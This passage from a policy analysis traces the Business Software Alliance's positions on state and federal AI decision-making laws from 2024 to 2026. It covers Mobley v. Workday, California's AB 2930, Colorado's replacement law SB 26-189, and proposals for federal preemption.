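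The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the facts in a complaint are true, but its reasoning exposes a weakness in BSA's categories. Lin distinguished Workday from spreadsheet makers by what their products do, although both are developers. Developers and deployers can still have separate duties under this reasoning, but it suggests that a developer whose product ranks or rejects people should have more responsibility than one whose product only stores or sorts information. BSA's proposal partly accounts for this by limiting assessments to high-risk uses.

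In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy affecting all of them, even though employers might give its recommendations different weight. Workday replied that customers can turn its AI features on or off, or ignore them. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, rates the fit between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

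The case has also shown how hard it can be to combine the two companies' information. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. Nor did Workday have to produce its customers' applicant data, since it had no legal right to demand it from them. But according to Maatman and colleagues, some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. A law could avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to keep test results that regulators can see.

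Most of the remaining claims survived another challenge in June 2026. By then Mobley had three fellow plaintiffs, and the case included claims of sex discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin let claims under California law continue and said Workday could be directly liable under it for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers were liable. Law360 reported that in July the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the age claims.

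Workday denies that its tools discriminate. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider class actions that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company said there was no evidence its AI features had scored or screened most of the 15,000, and that employers made the decisions. Workday also said applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

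The comparison of employers would be strong evidence if it covered rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages. But most job applicants are rejected or get no answer, so similar reports from both groups of employers are weak evidence of whether the software hurt older applicants' chances. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap. Workday said their expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

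Lin is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

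## What BSA supported and opposed in state bills, 2024 to 2026

Congress did not pass the law that Espinel asked for in 2023, and BSA spent much of the next three years responding to state bills. Several of these bills would have required impact assessments and risk-management programs. BSA generally supported both requirements, but it asked legislators to cover fewer decisions and limit who could enforce the law.

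### California's AB 2930

AB 2930, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2024, would have required companies to assess the automated tools they build or use for "consequential decisions", most state bills' term for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Pensyl wrote in BSA's April 9 letter on the bill that its approach "aligns well" with BSA's 2021 guide (BSA, 2024). She supported mandatory assessments, separate duties for developers and deployers, and risk-management programs, which the bill calls governance programs.

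Pensyl also asked for changes, most of which would have lightened these duties. The most important was to narrow the range of decisions the bill covered. The bill applied to any decision relating to "the impact of, or the cost, terms, or availability of" a listed service. Pensyl warned that this could cover software that schedules medical appointments, since scheduling affects the availability of care. She wanted the bill to cover only decisions that determine whether someone is eligible for a service and result in that person receiving it or being denied it.

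That would have solved the scheduling problem, but it might also have excluded some serious decisions. For example, software that sets interest rates for borrowers a bank has already approved would arguably no longer count, even if it gave women higher rates than similar men. Pensyl also wanted to drop most software that assigns tasks to workers, such as a tool that schedules shifts at a fast-food restaurant.

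She then asked for a weaker test for discrimination. The bill required an "adverse impact analysis", which compares a tool's effects on different groups. Pensyl objected that companies often lack the data, since a bank, for example, has no record of its customers' genetic status. She proposed an assessment of "reasonably foreseeable risks" based on the data a company already had. Few people would want banks to collect genetic data, but the same wording would let an employer that had never recorded applicants' race describe the risk of racial bias in writing without measuring whether its tool rejected more Black applicants.

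Pensyl wanted California to accept assessments done under other laws, or under frameworks such as NIST's, if they were "reasonably comparable" in scope and effect. This would have reduced duplicated work by letting a company use one assessment in several states. But NIST's framework has no clear test for whether a company has followed it, so a regulator might find it hard to decide what was comparable. Pensyl also asked that developers describe their training data instead of the data a customer would later put into the tool, which developers often can't see.

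Companies would have had two years to prepare after the governor signed the bill. This is consistent with Espinel's advice to Congress seven months earlier not to wait, because a legislature can act quickly and still give companies time to hire staff and write policies.

Finally, Pensyl wanted the state attorney general to be the only enforcer, while the bill also gave powers to local prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department. She argued that a single enforcer would interpret the law consistently. She also asked that courts not make companies pay the other side's legal fees, and that companies have 30 days instead of seven to give the Civil Rights Department an assessment it requested.

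### Opposition from business and civil liberties groups

On the same day, 21 business groups opposed the bill in *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024), a letter from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The other signers included the California Chamber of Commerce and several insurance associations. BSA did not sign the letter, but it also wanted a narrower definition of consequential decisions and enforcement by the attorney general alone.

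The coalition disagreed with BSA about assessments. It called yearly assessments burdensome, especially for small companies, and complained that developers and deployers would each have to analyze things that only the other knew. BSA had started from the same gap in knowledge but concluded that developers and deployers should do different kinds of assessment.

The coalition also opposed a right to opt out of automated decisions where "technically feasible". It warned that an emergency room might have to stop to offer patients that choice before using software to decide whom to treat first. Pensyl did not mention the opt-out.

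Both business groups and their critics objected to the phrase "controlling factor", for opposite reasons. AB 2930 covered tools designed to make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in one. The coalition feared this would include tools that only advised a human. Civil liberties groups worried about bills that applied only to tools meant to be "the controlling factor". Scherer of CDT told The Record that this wording "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could avoid such a law by saying a recruiter made the final choice, even if the recruiter rarely looked beyond the software's top candidates.

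Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that software controls from those in which an informed person remains in charge. The distinction is reasonable, but someone has to check which kind of decision a company is making. New York City's hiring law lets employers judge for themselves which kind theirs are, and few have published audits.

The Record traced the phrase to a model bill that Workday had sent to state lawmakers. Workday is a BSA member, but the model bill was Workday's own. Pensyl cited a tool that is "a controlling factor" in hiring as an example of something more serious than shift scheduling, but she did not ask California to adopt that wording.

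Another dispute was over whether individuals could sue. An earlier version of the California proposal let them sue companies that broke the law. Workday endorsed the bill after legislators removed that right, according to *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024). Workday argued that judges often lack technical expertise and might reach inconsistent decisions. Sorelle Friedler, a professor at Haverford College who studies AI bias, answered that suing is "generally how American society asserts our rights".

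The restriction applied only to violations of the bill, so someone like Derek Mobley could still have sued under existing discrimination law. But a rejected applicant could not have sued an employer for skipping its assessment. Only a public enforcer could have done that, and BSA wanted to reduce the number of enforcers to one.

### Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia

AB 2930 did not become law. BSA was more positive about a similar Connecticut bill, SB 2. In BSA's *Connecticut AI Bill Takes Workable Approach* (April 24, 2024), Matthew Lenz, the group's senior director of state advocacy, praised the bill for requiring both impact assessments and risk-management programs. He called it "generally workable" but added that BSA was still studying the latest version. He did not discuss who should enforce the bill or how it defined the decisions it covered.

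Two weeks later, BSA gave Colorado's SB 205 a more cautious welcome. In BSA's *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (2024), Craig Albright, who leads BSA's work with US governments, approved of the same two requirements but was concerned that parts of the bill did not reflect the different roles of developers and deployers. He did not say which parts, but he hoped that regulators would correct this when they wrote the detailed rules. Lenz and Albright both repeated BSA's request for a federal law on high-risk uses.

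Under both bills, companies would assess their own systems and tell the attorney general if they found discrimination. Bedayn and colleagues reported that Colorado's branch of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, opposed SB 205. Unions worried that relying on companies to report themselves would make it harder to catch discrimination before it hurt anyone. Connecticut's bill failed that year, but Colorado enacted SB 205.

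BSA's tone had changed by March 2025, when Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, another bill on high-risk AI. Speaking for BSA, Curry thanked Youngkin for his "careful consideration" and said the veto reflected a growing view in both parties that legislators should be cautious (BSA, 2025). She also said the bill had "focused on the right set of issues". She did not say whether BSA had wanted a veto, or mention impact assessments or risk-management programs.

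Curry had called assessments "critical tools" the month before, so that omission alone doesn't show that BSA had changed its mind. But BSA did not treat the veto as a loss, even though it had been asking for laws on high-risk AI for almost four years.

In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed SB 205 until June 30, 2026. BSA announced in a headline that it "praises" the Senate's vote for the delay. Pensyl was less direct in the accompanying quotation, saying that a proposed compromise "fell short" and that Colorado could now write "clearer, more practical rules for high-risk AI" (BSA, 2025). She did not say which existing rules she wanted to keep. The new date gave companies slightly more than two years from the law's passage, about as long as she had requested in California.

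### Colorado drops the assessments

The law never took effect in its original form. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, based on the unanimous recommendations of a group that Governor Jared Polis had convened. The bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

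Colorado's replacement law removed the requirements for risk-management programs and annual impact assessments, both of which BSA had praised in 2024. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) lists both among the old law's "most burdensome requirements".

Instead, the new law requires companies to notify people when they use a covered tool. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide only where "commercially reasonable". Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, argued in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose a job or a home through such decisions "deserve to know what criteria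 went into that decision".

These rights help when a decision rests on a factual mistake, but they are less useful against a pattern of bias. A woman turned down by a bank might learn that its software used her employment history, but she would not learn that it ranked women lower than men overall, because she would see only her own case. An impact assessment could have found that pattern before the bank used the software.

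The law does improve on BSA's proposal in one respect, by requiring developers to give customers a description of the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. BSA's list for developers covered much the same information but included no duty to share it.

The table compares the final law with what Pensyl had supported or requested in California.

| Subject | BSA's position on AB 2930 | Colorado's 2026 law |
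|---|---|---|
| Assessments and risk programs | Require both | Requires neither |
| Decisions covered | Those that determine eligibility and whether a person gets the service | Also pay, and prices or terms that seriously limit access |
| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone |
| Chance to correct violations | Keep it, without criminal liability for false statements | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |
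| Time to prepare | Two years | Less than eight months |

BSA therefore got the enforcement system it preferred, but not the duties it had wanted that system to enforce. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives the state's law department only $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, enough for less than half of one full-time employee.

### BSA's objections to the new law

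BSA opposed the replacement. In BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (May 4, 2026), Albright objected that it would cover too much, disrupt contracts and make developers liable for decisions "outside of their control". BSA did not oppose it for removing the assessments, but Albright said a better law would have companies "undertake robust assessments".

In a letter to a Senate committee the next day, Pensyl did not ask it to restore the required assessments or risk programs. BSA now referred to "robust testing", whereas Albright had mentioned robust assessments. Pensyl welcomed the removal of disclosures to the attorney general, although under the 2024 bill these had included reports of any discrimination a company found. BSA sent a second committee the same text on May 6.

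Pensyl proposed replacing the bill's liability rules with a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Doctors and drivers already have such duties. Legislators would list actions that a company could take to meet the standard. The list could include impact assessments, but Pensyl did not say what should be on it. If assessments were only one way to show reasonable care, a company might be free to skip them. The law that Colorado was replacing had also combined a duty of reasonable care with specific tasks, including assessments, so BSA could have asked the legislature to keep that part.

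Albright's complaint about liability is only partly right. Under the bill as it stood when BSA objected, a developer could be liable for unlawful discrimination only if a customer used its tool as the developer had intended or advertised and the tool materially influenced the decision. If a bank bought software to rank loan applicants but used it to set employees' pay, the developer would not be liable under this rule. A court would also divide fault according to each company's share.

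Even so, developers could face lawsuits over decisions they had not made. If a bank's staff treated every low ranking as a rejection, the developer could have to defend itself in court, even if it eventually showed that the bank was mostly at fault. BSA's concern is reasonable in a case like this. But *Mobley v. Workday* suggests that developers whose products screen people may face such lawsuits even without a new law.

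Albright was right that the bill would disrupt contracts, because it cancels any clause that makes one company pay for the other's discriminatory conduct. If a court found a developer 60% at fault and a bank 40%, the developer could not use its contract to make the bank pay the developer's share. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) urged companies to review their contracts immediately. The rule protects small customers who have little power to negotiate, and it gives developers a financial reason to look for bias.

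BSA's objection to the definitions is weaker. The bill covers a tool if its output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the result, including by ranking or scoring people. That closes most of the "controlling factor" loophole. Pensyl wanted legislators to revise six definitions but offered no new wording. She warned against regulating everyday uses such as organizing files and detecting cyberattacks, but the bill already excluded cybersecurity and tools that only organize information for a person to review. It also excluded routine scheduling, her main worry in California.

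The legislature did not adopt her main suggestions. The definitions she criticized are the same in the signed law as in the Colorado General Assembly's introduced version of *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). In the liability section, legislators mostly replaced "other law" with "existing law". They also reworded an exemption for insurers and added the enforcement money.

The Colorado General Assembly's official page for the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists no action after Polis signed it. The law will apply to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general can still write rules clarifying when a tool "materially influences" a decision.

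### What BSA wants from Congress now

BSA has long said it would prefer one national law, but it has changed what it proposes as a first step. In BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (January 21, 2026), Albright suggested that when Congress sets rules on a specific AI issue, those rules should override state laws on the same issue, while states could keep making laws on everything else. A week later, in *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the R Street Institute, a think tank, and other groups went further by asking Congress to suspend certain state AI laws while it worked out a national framework.

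Albright cited the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, as an example of an issue ready for a federal law. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier models, partly because of fears that the models could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Albright proposed that their developers write safety plans and disclose information about them.

A frontier-model law is quite different from Espinel's 2023 request, which covered decisions about people even when the software was fairly simple. It would not address a basic résumé filter that rejects older applicants. Albright did not ask for a law on high-risk uses, but he did not rule one out, since he wrote that frontier safety was only one of many issues. A frontier safety law may be easier to pass, since he chose the topic as an area where Congress might agree.

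Under Albright's principle, a federal law on frontier safety would not override Colorado's law on jobs and loans, but the law Espinel wanted probably would. Other cases are less clear because Albright did not explain how to decide whether two laws address the same issue. For example, if Congress required all AI developers to disclose information about their models, a developer might argue that Colorado could no longer require it to give documents to customers.

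The White House published its own framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome while keeping some general state laws, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the overridden laws would include those on developers' liability. A federal law based on the framework could therefore cancel the part of Colorado's act that BSA most disliked. Espinel welcomed the framework.

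In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft closer to Albright's example. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the draft would not directly cover most deployers, so an employer using AI to hire would probably have no new duties. The ban could also go further than Albright's principle if it stopped states from requiring bias tests during a model's development. BSA does not appear to have published a response to the draft.

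Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported on November 29 that technology companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was considering a federal "floor". A floor normally sets minimum rules and lets states add stricter ones, but Albright's principle would bar them from doing so on any issue that Congress had addressed.
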